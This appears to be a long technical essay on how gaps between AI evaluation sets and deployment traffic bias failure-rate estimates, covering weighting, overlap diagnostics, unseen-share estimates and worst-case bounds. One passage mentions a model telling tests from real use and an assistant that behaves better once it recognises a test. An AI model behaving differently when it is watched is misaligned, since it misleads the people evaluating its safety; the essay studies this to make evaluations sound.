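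The untested traffic may also be worse than average. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a logging system tends to avoid low-reward actions to spare its users, so the missing actions are likely to be the bad ones. Test sets, by contrast, often lack a context because it is hard to reproduce. For example, OpenAI's pipeline for simulating deployment could not process attachments. Such a context could plausibly be hard for the assistant too, though nobody can confirm this from the test runs.

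### Support is needed only where failures occur

The weighted estimate needs runs only where failures occur, so a weaker condition than positivity is enough for it:

if p(c) × r(c) > 0, then q(c) > 0

The condition holds in the 0% case but does not hold in the 5% case. Both cases produce the same evaluation data, so test runs can't show whether it holds. A developer needs some other reason to believe that failures in the missing context are impossible.

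Leaving a context out of the evaluation set does not bias the weighted estimate if the failure cannot happen in that context. Suppose the developer wants only the rate at which the assistant deletes a user's file by mistake, and the assistant can delete files only in long tool-using sessions, which make up 8% of traffic. The developer can then draw all 10,000 runs from long sessions and give each a weight of 0.08. If one long session in 1,000 ends in a mistaken deletion, the weighted estimate averages 0.08 × 0.001 = 0.00008, the correct rate for all traffic. The self-normalised estimate would average 0.001, 12.5 times too high, because it applies the long-session rate to chats in which the assistant can't delete anything.

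Harmful answers and false claims can occur in any context, so this argument doesn't cover them. To keep the deployment rate below one in 1,000, the failure rate with attached files would have to be below 0.0035 (about one in 286), which is a third of the rate in long sessions. A general belief that attached files cause few problems isn't enough to show this.

### Absent by design and absent by chance

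A context can be missing because the testing procedure could never have produced it, as with attached files, or because it didn't come up in this sample, as happens with long sessions in many 1,000-run evaluations. The developer can't tell which reason applies from the runs alone and has to look at how the evaluation drew them.

Lu and Basu make this distinction for clinical studies. They divide the target population into people whom the study's rules excluded, eligible people whom it rarely included, and people whom it represented well. The effect on the excluded group cannot be estimated without further assumptions, while the effect on the rarely included group can be, but only with a large variance. They separate the rarely included group from the well-represented group with a threshold, and suggest choosing it by deciding what share of the population to keep as well represented.

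Developers can accidentally treat a context that the tests missed by chance as one that the test design excludes. If they take q from the test design, long sessions keep their weight of 80 even when none occurs, and the Fay–Feuer upper limit accounts for them. If they instead compute q by counting runs, a context with no runs has a share of zero and an undefined weight. Long sessions then drop out of the calculation, as the attached files did, although another 1,000 runs would probably have included a long session.

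Gaps in overlap sometimes matter less in medicine. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas, 2020) gives the example of patients who almost never receive a drug because it is dangerous for them. Doctors already know what to do for these patients, so there is less need for an estimate. A developer can't dismiss a gap in the evaluation set this way, since users will attach files whether or not anyone has tested the assistant with them.

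### Where missing contexts and unstable weights meet

In practice, a tiny test share is almost the same as a share of zero, although they are completely different by definition. The table shows how evaluations of 10,000 runs change as the test share of long sessions shrinks and everything else stays practically the same. As before, the figures leave out attached files.

| Test share of long sessions | Expected long sessions | Weight | Standard deviation of the estimate | Evaluations with no long session | Evaluations with no long-session failure |
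|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 8 | 0.0008 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 80 | 0.0025 | under 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 800 | 0.008 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.025 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |

The expected estimate is 0.00093 in every row except the last, where it drops to 0.00013. A typical evaluation does not show this drop, because the estimate averages about 0.00013 in every row when no long session fails, and the share of evaluations with no such failure rises steadily to 100%. At a test share of 0.00001, the average stays correct only because a long session fails in about one evaluation in 1,000, adding 0.8 to the estimate. A developer who ran one of those evaluations would conclude that the assistant fails in four out of five uses.

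The warning signs also fade as the share shrinks. Once the expected number of long sessions falls well below one, most evaluations contain none, and the developer sees stable weights and reports a low failure rate with a small standard error. The last row of the table has the smallest standard deviation, so choosing a design by that measure would favor never testing long sessions.

Lu and Basu prove a general version of the pattern in the fourth column. For a broad class of estimators, the lowest achievable variance grows without limit as the chance of including some type of participant approaches zero. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving each missing point in their examples a very small probability would restore support without changing the results. If the assistant's test design gave sessions with attached files a chance of one in a million per run, positivity would hold, and each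 such session would have a weight of 20,000. But 99% of evaluations with 10,000 runs would still contain no such session. The 0% and 5% worlds would produce different data only when an attached-file session failed, which would happen in about one evaluation in 2,000 in the 5% world.

Bounded weights give a guarantee that weakens as the bound grows. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, show that if the test distribution covers the target and no weight exceeds w, the error rate on the target is at most w times the error rate in the test. For the three tested contexts, this limit is 80 × 0.00015, or 0.012, which is thirteen times the true rate but still informative. With a weight of 20,000, the limit would be 3, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 1. A developer can therefore check a test plan by multiplying the expected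 number of runs in each context, n × q(c), by a failure rate they would want to detect. For long sessions, this gives 0.1 expected failures.

### Merging and splitting contexts

The developer decides what counts as a context, and this decision can hide a positivity violation. Suppose the developer combines attached-file sessions and long sessions into one "complex sessions" context. Its traffic share is 0.10, its test share is 0.001 and its weight is 100. Every context now has a non-zero test share, but the ten runs in the new context are all long sessions. Using the weight of 100 therefore means assuming that attached-file sessions fail as often as long ones.

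| How the developer labels attached-file sessions | Weight of the merged context | Expected estimate | Assumed failure rate with attached files |
|---|---|---|---|
| As short chats | 0.87 | 0.00093 | 0.0001 |
| As coding help | 1.05 | 0.00093 | 0.0002 |
| As complex sessions, with the long sessions | 100 | 0.00113 | 0.01 |

The evaluation data are the same in all three rows, so if the developer has to show a rate below one in 1,000, whether the expected estimate passes depends only on the label. Merging can move the estimate towards the true rate or away from it. In the 5% world, 0.00113 is closer to the true rate than 0.00093 is, and in the 0% world it is further away.

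Ben-David and colleagues describe an extreme example of this in machine learning, in which two tasks have identical training data and identical target inputs. Reweighting the training data to match the target inputs cuts the learner's error from about 100% to about 0 in one task and raises it from about 0 to about 100% in the other. The tasks differ only in the labels of the target points, which the learner never sees.

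Splitting contexts makes it safer to assume equal failure rates, but it spreads the same runs over more cells. If long sessions divide equally among five languages, the ten test runs average two per language, and about half of such evaluations will miss at least one language. Twenty yes/no features define about a million cells, and 10,000 runs can fill at most 1% of them. Real traffic concentrates in far fewer cells, so the share of traffic in cells without test runs measures the damage better than the number of those cells.

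### Overlap with many features, and free text

Statisticians who study treatments face the same conflict. They compare treated and untreated patients who share the same recorded characteristics, and they usually record as many characteristics as they can to make the comparison fair. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this makes overlap, their name for positivity, much harder to satisfy, because the more is known about each patient, the easier it is to predict whether that patient was treated.

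Small differences between deployment and test traffic multiply across features. Suppose a developer describes each session by independent yes/no features, each present in 60% of deployment traffic and 50% of test runs. A session's weight is the product of one factor per feature, 1.2 if the feature is present and 0.8 if it is absent. The average squared weight is then 1.04 to the power of the number of features. With 100 features, the weights-only formula gives 10,000 runs an effective sample size of about 200. With 200 features, it is about 4. Positivity still holds, because every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the test.

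D'Amour and colleagues show that if the weights stay below a fixed limit, the average difference between the two groups must shrink towards zero as the number of features grows, unless the features are strongly correlated. For independent yes/no features and weights between 1/99 and 99, their bound on the average difference is about 4.9 divided by the square root of the number of features. With 10,000 features, the test frequencies would have to be within 5 percentage points of the traffic frequencies on average, which is a demanding standard for prompts that testers wrote by hand.

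They also link overlap to classification. If a program can tell test runs from deployment records nearly every time, the two groups barely overlap. For example, if a program is right 99% of the time on an equal mix of both, at most 10% of the records can have weights between 1/9 and 9. Dropping the traffic that doesn't overlap, a common remedy, would remove most of it, and the estimate would describe a different population.

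GPT-5.2 is already a classifier of this kind for AI evaluations. In the study by Williams and colleagues, it distinguished traditional tests from real conversations almost every time. If "looks like real use to the model" were a context, it would contain about 95% of the traffic and at most 1.1% of the test runs. Its weight, the ratio of those shares, would be at least 86, and it would be undefined for some evaluations because none of their runs would fall in that context.

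This matters only if the feature affects failures. D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information that predicts only which group a patient belongs to, as long as the comparison stays fair without it. A developer could likewise ignore a formatting quirk that identifies test prompts but doesn't change the assistant's behaviour. But if the assistant uses the quirk to recognise a test and then behaves better, the quirk affects the failure rate, and ignoring it would break the assumption of equal rates.

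Free text is the hardest case because almost every prompt is unique. If each prompt is its own context, a sample of test prompts and a sample of logged prompts will hardly ever share one. Suppose there were a trillion equally likely prompts and each sample held 10,000. The expected number of matches would be 0.0001 if both samples came from the same distribution and zero if the distributions had nothing in common, so the developer couldn't tell from the number of matches whether the test covers the traffic. Ben-David and colleagues observe something similar about large domains. If no point appears in both samples, any pattern of labels is consistent with "same context, same rate", so the assumption has no practical content.

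Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, later showed that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. Pagnoni and colleagues caution against generalising from such results. They argue that the hard cases in these proofs require the learner to memorise unrelated labels, so they would be just as hard if the training and target distributions were identical. Estimating a failure rate is also easier than predicting each outcome, provided the developer knows the weights, but with free text the developer has to estimate them from samples that share no prompts.

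Any workable method for free text therefore relies on some summary of the prompt, such as a topic, a length band or a cluster of similar texts. D'Amour and colleagues describe two assumptions under which a summary is enough. The first is that a prompt's inclusion in the test depends only on the summary. If the developer drew prompts at random from past traffic within each topic, this holds for topics, and overlap in topics guarantees overlap in full texts. There is no such guarantee for prompts that testers wrote themselves. The second assumption is that failures depend only on a few features of the prompt, so overlap in those features is enough. The developer makes the same assumption when merging contexts, and in both cases it needs support from outside the data.

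Automatic summaries can make missing contexts harder to see. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) examines methods that learn a compressed description of each input, chosen so that training data and target data look alike. It mainly objects that such a match doesn't reveal what information the compression discarded. A developer who groups prompts with a language model and finds test runs in every group could have the same problem. If the grouping ignores whether a file is attached, sessions with attachments will fall into groups that already contain plenty of test runs, and the table of weights will show no missing traffic.

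## Finding out how much traffic is unsupported

A sample of deployment contexts can show how much traffic an evaluation set leaves out, even if nobody has recorded which sessions failed. Medical researchers have had similar checks for years but often skip them. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking for violations.

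### The average weight

When the developer knows the shares p and q, the average weight over the test runs should be 1. The expected weight of a single run is

Σ_c q(c) × [p(c) / q(c)] = Σ_c p(c), summed over the contexts with q(c) > 0

If the test can contain every context, this sum is 1. In the invented example it is 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.98, and the missing 0.02 is the share of traffic with attached files.

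The average from a single evaluation is noisy. In 10,000 runs, each long tool-using session adds 0.008 to the average, and the number of these sessions varies by about three either way. The average therefore has a standard deviation of 0.025, which is more than the shortfall of 0.02. With thirteen long sessions instead of ten, the average is 1.004 and no traffic seems to be missing. About one evaluation in five has at least thirteen. The shortfall can also look too large: in the 37% of 1,000-run evaluations with no long session, the average is about 0.90, as if the test design left out a tenth of the traffic. The developer would need about 63,000 runs for the shortfall to be twice the standard deviation.

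A developer who knows the shares can avoid this noise by adding up p over the contexts the test can contain, which gives exactly 0.98. Averaging the weights over the runs is more useful when the weights come from a model and there is no table of shares to add up. In that case, an average far from 1 can also mean that the weights are wrong.

The developer has to do this check on the original weights, because self-normalising resets the average to 1. Capping the weights at 10 lowers the expected average to 0.91, and that 9% shortfall combines the 2% of missing traffic with the 7% that the cap removed.

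An average weight of 1 shows only that the test covers the contexts on the developer's list. If the developer left conversations with attachments out of the traffic sample, as OpenAI did in its study of simulated deployment, the remaining traffic shares would still add up to 1, and the average weight would still be 1. Porter (2011) similarly warns in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that well-behaved weights are not enough to rule out positivity violations in medical studies.

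### A classifier for deployment and test records

Adding up shares is impractical when sessions have many features. The developer can instead pool equal numbers of deployment and test records and train a classifier to estimate s, the probability that a record came from deployment. The weight follows from this probability:

estimated weight = s / (1 − s)

Medical researchers apply the same idea. Dahabreh and colleagues use characteristics recorded before treatment to model who takes part in a trial, so they need no outcomes from patients outside the trial. A context with s close to 1 occurs almost only in deployment.

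The table shows what a classifier might produce for the assistant from 10,000 records of each kind. Most classifiers never output a probability of exactly 1. To imitate this, we add one record to every count before computing s.

| Context | Deployment records | Test records | Estimated s | Estimated weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 5,000 | 6,000 | 0.455 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
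| Coding help | 4,000 | 3,990 | 0.501 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long tool-using sessions | 800 | 10 | 0.986 | 73 | 80 |
| Sessions with attached files | 200 | 0 | 0.995 | 201 | undefined |

The sessions with attached files get a weight of 201, which looks like just a larger weight than the long sessions' 73. The share of traffic the developer flags as unsupported depends on the threshold for s. Flagging every record with s above 0.98 flags 10% of the traffic, while a threshold of 0.99 flags 2% and 0.999 flags none.

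More careful modelling can't determine whether records with attached files are rare in the test distribution or missing from it. If a sample of 10,000 test records contains none, the rule of three shows only that their test share is probably below 0.0003. Their deployment share is 0.02, so their weight is probably above 0.02 / 0.0003, or 67. We can tell only from the test design whether their test share is zero, which would make the weight infinite.

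The classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to missing traffic, because it can be near 50% even when the overlap is incomplete. With the counts in the table, even the best classifier would be right only 55% of the time, although the test contains no sessions with attached files. Training for overall accuracy also does little to make a classifier separate out these sessions, which are 2% of the traffic. Labelling them all as test records would lower its accuracy by only one percentage point.

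The classifier can miss unsupported traffic or flag traffic that is supported. If the records don't note attachments, it can't identify the sessions that have them. A very flexible classifier can memorise its training records and separate two samples of the same traffic, so the developer should score only records that it was not trained on.

Lu and Basu applied this kind of check to a US trial of methadone versus buprenorphine for opioid addiction. They compared 1,094 trial participants with 166,270 people who entered treatment in 2021. They used logistic regression to estimate each person's chance of being in the trial from age, sex, race, and injection and other drug use, then combined these estimates with the trial's exclusion rules.

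| Group | People | Share of the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the trial's rules (under 18 or pregnant) | 3,071 | 2% |
| Eligible, but with extreme weights | 13,487 | 8% |
| Well represented | 149,712 | 90% |

Lu and Basu chose the 90% in advance, so the 8% is what was left after the exclusions and doesn't measure how badly the trial recruited. The largest poorly represented group the model identified was 4,456 Black people aged 55 to 64 who did not inject drugs or depend on other substances. An AI developer could use a list of such groups to decide which tests to write next.

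The 2% came from the trial's rules, and only part of it could have been found from the data. About 5% of the women in the target population were pregnant, so a trial that recruited them in proportion would have had about 17 pregnant participants among its 343 women. The actual trial had none, which chance can't plausibly explain. But only 92 people in the target population were under 18, so a trial of this size that admitted minors in proportion would have had 0.6 of them on average, and more than half of such trials would have had none.

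### Contexts that appear only once

Once developers know which contexts are missing, they can write tests for them. Suppose a developer labels a random sample of logged sessions and adds test runs for every label in it. The test will still miss traffic whose labels did not come up in the sample. A method devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how much. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to their code-breaking work in the Second World War. If the sample contains n sessions, the estimate is

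unseen share of traffic ≈ (number of labels that appear exactly once) / n

The denominator is the number of sessions, not the number of labels. To see why the formula works, consider a label with traffic share p. It is absent from the sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the average share of traffic in unseen labels is

Σ p × (1 − p)ⁿ

The label appears exactly once with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all labels and dividing by n gives the average of the Good–Turing estimate:

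Σ p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ by a factor of (1 − p), which is almost 1 for any label rare enough to be missed. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) put one question about oil producers to a language model fifteen times and grouped the answers by meaning. The six groups contained 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 answers. Three groups contained only one answer, so the estimated chance that the next answer has a new meaning is 3/15, or 0.20. The researchers had set the true value for the example at 0.21.

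The match is this close partly by luck, because one more or one fewer singleton (a label that appears exactly once) would have moved the estimate by 0.07. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 0.5, and pulls harder when singletons make up more of the sample. In the example it raises the estimate to 0.204. But if there are no singletons, their formula leaves the estimate at zero, so the correction can't help when a developer is most likely to be overconfident.

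Estimates of the unseen share are steadier in larger samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, so the typical error for 10,000 sessions is no more than 0.008. The error is usually much smaller when few labels are rare. Suppose the developer of the assistant uses several hundred labels that combine language, tool and file type, and 60 of them appear once in 10,000 logged sessions. The estimated unseen share is 60/10,000, or 0.006, and chance variation in the count typically changes it by about 0.0008.

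The estimate describes the distribution that produced the sample. If the developer applies it to the test runs, it estimates how much of the test mix is still unseen, and sessions with attached files don't affect it because they have no share in that mix. Counting only singletons in a sample of traffic also misses the gap. Even the rarest of the assistant's four contexts appears about 200 times in 10,000 logged sessions, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. That is correct, because the sample contains every context, but the evaluation set still lacks one of them. The developer also has to count the logged sessions whose label has no test runs. About 200 of the 10,000 would have attached files, so the unsupported share is 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

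The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent. If one person opens five sessions of the same unusual kind, a label that would have been a singleton appears five times and the estimate falls. Sampling one session per user would avoid this, but it would estimate a share of users instead of a share of traffic. The estimate also depends on how broad the labels are. If every prompt is its own label, nearly all labels are singletons and the estimate is close to 1. If the labels are very broad, the estimate is close to 0, however much the sessions within a label differ.

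### Simulating the evaluation

The checks so far estimate how much traffic is missing. In *Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption*, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) instead measure how much missing or rare groups distort the final estimate. They use a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model rather than resampling the observed runs. Wang, Petersen and colleagues developed this method earlier for medical studies, in *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*.

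Porter sets out the steps, which carry over to AI evaluation. The developer fits a model of which contexts enter the test and another of how often the system fails in each context. Together they define an artificial world whose deployment failure rate the developer can calculate by averaging the second model over the logged contexts. The developer then simulates many evaluations in this world, recomputes the weights and the weighted estimate each time, and compares the results with the known rate:

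estimated bias = average of the simulated estimates − failure rate in the artificial world

Porter suggests treating the result as a warning sign if the bias is at least as large as the standard error, or if correcting for the bias would change the conclusion.

The failure model has no data on the assistant's sessions with attached files, so the diagnostic multiplies their share of traffic by a guessed failure rate. If the guess is 0.01, the true rate for long sessions, the estimated bias is −0.02 × 0.01, or −0.0002. This is larger than the standard error of 0.00013 from a typical evaluation, so the diagnostic gives a warning. If the model instead treats these sessions like short chats, the estimated bias is −0.000002 and there is no warning.

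Long sessions cause a different problem because nine out of ten evaluations contain no long-session failures. In those evaluations, a failure model based on the observed rates would set the failure rate for long sessions to zero. The simulated evaluations would then contain no long-session failures either, so the weighted estimate would look unbiased and precise.

Porter describes the diagnostic as deliberately optimistic because it simulates data from the same models that the estimate uses. Those models are correct in the simulation even if they are wrong in reality, so Porter advises against subtracting the estimated bias from the result. A large estimated bias is still a useful warning, because anyone who ignores it is relying on an "unsubstantiated hope" that the real data have less of a positivity problem than their own best model indicates.

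The diagnostic measures the effect of a cap better, because the test contains runs from the capped contexts. If it used the true failure rates, it would show the bias of about −0.0007 that a cap of 10 causes.

### When the evaluator has only summaries

Outside evaluators often can't see deployment traffic, and privacy rules can stop a company's own staff from reading it. Totals for each context are enough to calculate the missing share. The Good–Turing estimate needs only the number of singletons and the sample size. But if the company removes small groups from its summaries to protect privacy, the singletons disappear first and the estimate falls to zero. Training a classifier requires individual records, although these can be lists of labels without text.

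*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Microsoft researchers built for an assistant in an office software suite. The system labels each session on 21 dimensions inside a protected environment. A language model assigns the labels for 17 of them, such as the user's intent and the output format, and the other four, including the types of file attached, come directly from the session's metadata. Only the labels leave the protected environment. The system compares their distribution with that of a test set and reports an alignment score, which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if the test set is no closer to traffic than a random reshuffling of its own shares.

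For requests to create Excel documents, a test set that staff wrote by hand over the product's lifetime scored 0.284 against a week of traffic in April 2026, while a synthetic set generated to match the label frequencies scored 0.917. The assistant's accuracy, graded from 1 to 5 by another model, was 4.29 on the handwritten set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. Levit and colleagues conclude that conventional test sets inflate quality scores. But the lower accuracy could come from the new mix of requests, from having a language model write them, or from both, and the comparison measures average quality, not rare failures.

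A test set can also get a high alignment score while missing some contexts. Levit and colleagues chose a distance measure that reacts strongly when a category common in traffic is absent from the test, but the penalty for a rare category is small. By their formula, a test set that matched the assistant's traffic except for having no attached files would score about 0.81, and they class anything above two thirds as good. Averaging over 21 dimensions would further reduce the effect on the score. The label counts would show the gap, since attached file types are one of the dimensions.

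The score also compares each dimension separately, so a test set could include long sessions and attached files in the right proportions but never together, and still score close to 1. The system stores counts for pairs of labels, which would reveal this gap but not a missing combination of three.

Rare labels are the least reliable in the summaries. The researchers checked the labels by having a model write requests from them and then labelling those requests. Common emotions usually kept their labels, but rarer ones such as curiosity and uncertainty tended to be relabelled "neutral". If the labelling model makes the same mistake with an unusual kind of session, that session will be counted as a common kind, and the unsupported share of traffic will look smaller than it is.

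## What can still be said about failures in unsupported traffic

When a developer knows that 2% of the assistant's traffic is unsupported, only one number in the deployment failure rate is missing:

deployment rate = 0.00093 + 0.02 × (failure rate with attached files)

The developer could measure the failure rate in sessions with attached files by testing such sessions, but the test setup may not be able to process files before release. In that case, any claim about the overall failure rate in deployment depends on what the developer assumes about the missing rate. The responses below are ordered from the weakest assumptions to the strongest.

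### Reporting a rate for the tested traffic only

The developer can report the failure rate for only the supported 98% of traffic, which is 0.00093 / 0.98, or 0.00095. The self-normalised estimate converges to this value, so it is the right estimate for this narrower claim.

Medical statisticians often recommend narrowing the claim in this way. Matsouaka and Zhou argue that an average effect for a whole population is pure extrapolation wherever one treatment group has no comparable patients. They advise "moving the goalpost" to the patients for whom the data allow a comparison, and saying openly that the question has changed. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), a retrospective on LaLonde's 1986 test of statistical methods against a job-training experiment, concludes that when the groups overlap poorly, trimming the sample often matters more than the choice of estimator.

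Many statisticians also drop or give less weight to groups that the data cover thinly. Matsouaka and Zhou describe a rule of thumb from Crump and colleagues, who discard patients whose estimated probability of treatment is below 0.1 or above 0.9. According to *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015), Crump and colleagues' method chooses the cut-off that minimises the variance of the estimate for the remaining patients. Overlap weights instead reduce a patient's weight gradually as the probability of treatment approaches 0 or 1.

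For the assistant, the corresponding probability is s, the chance that a record in the classifier's pooled sample came from deployment. A test run with importance weight w gets an overlap weight of w / (1 + w), which is always below 1. With overlap weights, long tool-using sessions count about twice as much as short chats, instead of 96 times as much.

| Target | Long sessions in the target | Failure rate |
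|---|---|---|
| All tested contexts | 8.2% | 0.00095 |
| Overlap weights | 0.2% | 0.00016 |
| Contexts with s between 0.1 and 0.9 | none | 0.00014 |

Both refinements stabilize the estimate by removing, or nearly removing, the sessions where most of the known failures occur. But users do start long sessions, so a developer who narrows the claim should exclude only the contexts with no test runs.

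Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, object to narrowing the population even in medicine. They argue that doing so answers a different question and gives decision makers no guidance about the people left out. Doctors still have to treat those patients somehow, and "abstaining from a decision is a decision". Anyone who applies the narrow result to everyone assumes that the effect is the same in the people included and those left out.

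That misreading can produce large errors. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, used data from a 1988–89 Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. The experiment assigned the bonuses at random, so the researchers knew the true effect. They then resampled the data so that the treated and untreated groups overlapped poorly, and trimmed people with extreme probabilities of treatment. As the region of poor overlap grew, the confidence intervals from the trimmed data contained the whole group's effect less often.

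Before applying 0.00095 to all of the assistant's traffic, the developer would need to show that sessions with attached files fail no more often than that. By the rule of three, this would take about 3,200 graded sessions with attached files and no failures, and a developer with that many would no longer be missing data on these sessions.

The developer can make the narrow claim true of the whole deployment by switching off attachments. Sachdeva and colleagues compared three similar options for recommender systems: barring the system from actions that never occur in the log, predicting the missing rewards with a model, and considering only candidate systems that rarely take unlogged actions. They found the last option particularly effective, partly because it explicitly limits the risk. The assistant's developer could likewise offer attachments to only one user in twenty at first, which would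 cut the unsupported share from 2% to about 0.1%. The traffic might shift in other ways too, since users without the feature may paste long documents into the chat.

### Worst-case bounds

The developer can also make a claim about all traffic without assuming anything about how often sessions with attached files fail, because a failure rate must lie between 0 and 1. If none of these sessions fail, the deployment rate is 0.00093. If all of them fail, it is 0.02093. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) applies them to logged data with missing actions.

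Let U be the unsupported share of traffic and T the sum of p(c) × r(c) over the tested contexts. Then

T ≤ deployment rate ≤ T + U

This interval has width U. More runs make the estimate of T more precise, but U depends only on which contexts the test can contain. The bound for capped weights has the same form, with the traffic share that the cap removed in place of U.

The developer needs T + U to be below a limit to show that the deployment rate is below it. T can't be negative, so U alone must be below the limit. A developer therefore can't show a rate below one in 10,000 this way if more than one use in 10,000 is unsupported, even after a billion runs without a failure. The assistant's unsupported share is 200 times that limit. For a limit of one in 1,000, the tested contexts already account for 0.00093, so the unsupported share must be below 0.00007, or seven uses in 100,000.

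Sampling error widens the interval further. When a 10,000-run evaluation contains no failures, the Fay–Feuer upper limit for the tested contexts is 0.024, and adding 0.02 for the missing traffic gives 0.044. The missing traffic adds more uncertainty to a comparison between two versions of the assistant than to a single rate. Either version might always fail with attached files while the other never does, so the difference between them can move by up to 0.02 in either direction. The resulting interval is 0.04 wide, while the rates are near 0.001.

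Sometimes a developer can justify a ceiling below 1 on the failure rate without grading any sessions. Suppose the failure is mistakenly deleting a user's file, and logs show that the assistant has access to a deletion tool in only one in 50 sessions with attached files. The failure rate in sessions with attached files then can't exceed 0.02, so the width shrinks to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Logs are enough to support this ceiling because access to the tool is much more common than mistaken deletions. No such ceiling exists for false claims or harmful answers, which need no special tool.

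### Finding the rate that would change the decision

The upper bound assumes that every session with an attached file fails, which few developers would believe. Sensitivity analysis instead asks how high the missing rate would have to be to change a decision:

critical rate = (limit − T) / U

| Failure rate with attached files | Multiple of the average tested rate | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
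| 0.0035 | 3.7 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 (as in long sessions) | 11 | 0.00113 |
| 0.0465 | 49 | 0.00186 (double T) |
| 0.2035 | 214 | 0.005 |

If the developer needs a rate below 0.005, one in five sessions with attached files could fail and the assistant would still pass. Users would probably notice failures that frequent, so the claim looks safe if the failure is visible. If the limit is 0.001, the critical rate for sessions with attached files is only 0.0035.

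Lu and Basu built their analysis of opioid treatment around such multiples. In the original trial, 74% of patients on methadone completed treatment, compared with 46% on buprenorphine. For the 90% of the real-world population that the trial represented well, they estimated a difference of 24.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 18.3 to 31.1. They then assumed that the effect was k₁ times as large in the 2% whom the trial's rules excluded, and k₂ times as large in the 8% whom it rarely recruited:

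overall effect = (0.02 × k₁ + 0.08 × k₂ + 0.90) × 24.9

They varied both multiples from −4 to 4. Methadone still had the higher completion rate at −4, where the formula gives 0.5 × 24.9, or about 12 points.

This range covers almost everything that could happen. Two completion rates can't differ by more than 100 points, and four times 24.9 is 99.6, so a multiple of −4 is practically the worst case. Methadone's advantage remains even then because it is large and the group about whom the trial gives little or no information is small, at 10% of people.

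The same range would be far too narrow for the assistant. Its failure rate in the tested contexts averages 0.00095, so the multiple for attached files could be anything from 0 to about 1,050. A maximum of 4 would give a deployment rate of 0.00101 and rule out attached files being as risky as long sessions. Developers who borrow a range from medical research could easily report a reassuring result that comes only from their choice of range. Lu and Basu's simulations don't help with choosing a range, because they give the method the correct multiples.

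Unstable weights add a second problem, because the critical rate depends on T, which the developer can only estimate. In the typical evaluation, where one short chat and one coding run fail, the estimate is 0.00018. The critical rate for a limit of 0.001 then appears to be 0.041, about twelve times its true value of 0.0035. The developer would conclude that traffic with attached files could fail 4% of the time without breaching the limit. Using the upper confidence bound for T would avoid this mistake, but that bound is 0.024, which is above the 0.001 limit, so no failure rate with attached files would be low enough.

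### Bounding the missing rate by nearby contexts

A developer may think that attached files resemble something the tests did cover. Khan and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. They assume that the average outcome can't change faster than some rate L as the circumstances change. If d(u, c) is the distance between an untested context u and a tested context c, then

r(u) ≤ r(c) + L × d(u, c)

Each tested context gives one such upper limit, and the lowest applies. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign gives the lower limits, of which the highest applies. A large L allows failure rates to differ sharply between similar contexts, and as L grows the limits widen to the worst-case bounds.

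They tried this on records of visits to the Yahoo front page from May 2009, when the site picked a featured article for each visitor at random. They simulated a more selective site that showed some visitors only the articles they were expected to like, then estimated the click rates of less selective sites from that site's records alone. With L set to 1, their bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and the gain was largest when the two sites were most alike. A prediction model without bounds overestimated the click rates.

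Distance has an obvious meaning for web visitors, who have numerical features, but the developer has to define it for the assistant's four contexts. The simplest choice is to put every pair of contexts one step apart. The tested rates run from 0.0001 to 0.01, so L must be at least 0.0099. If L equals 0.0099, the rate with attached files can be at most 0.0001 + 0.0099, or 0.01. Under these choices, the smoothness assumption just means that attached files are no riskier than the riskiest tested context. The deployment rate is then at most 0.00113, far below the worst-case limit of 0.02093 but still above one in 1,000.

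The developer can't confidently estimate L from the tests. Khan and colleagues stress that the tested region gives only a minimum for L, since outcomes may vary much more abruptly outside it. They also warn that when features are categories instead of numbers, average outcomes may differ greatly between categories. Failure rates can jump even between similar requests, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful ones.

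For rare failures, even the minimum is hard to estimate. In the typical evaluation, the observed rates are 1/6,000 for short chats, 1/3,990 for coding runs and zero for the ten long sessions. The largest difference is about 0.00025, a fortieth of the true one, so the failure rate looks almost the same across contexts. The resulting upper bound on the deployment rate is 0.00019, only a fifth of the true rate for the tested contexts alone. If the developer allows for sampling error, ten long sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3. Applying the same limit to attached files gives an upper bound of 0.024 + 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.03, which is not much better than the worst-case figure of 0.044.

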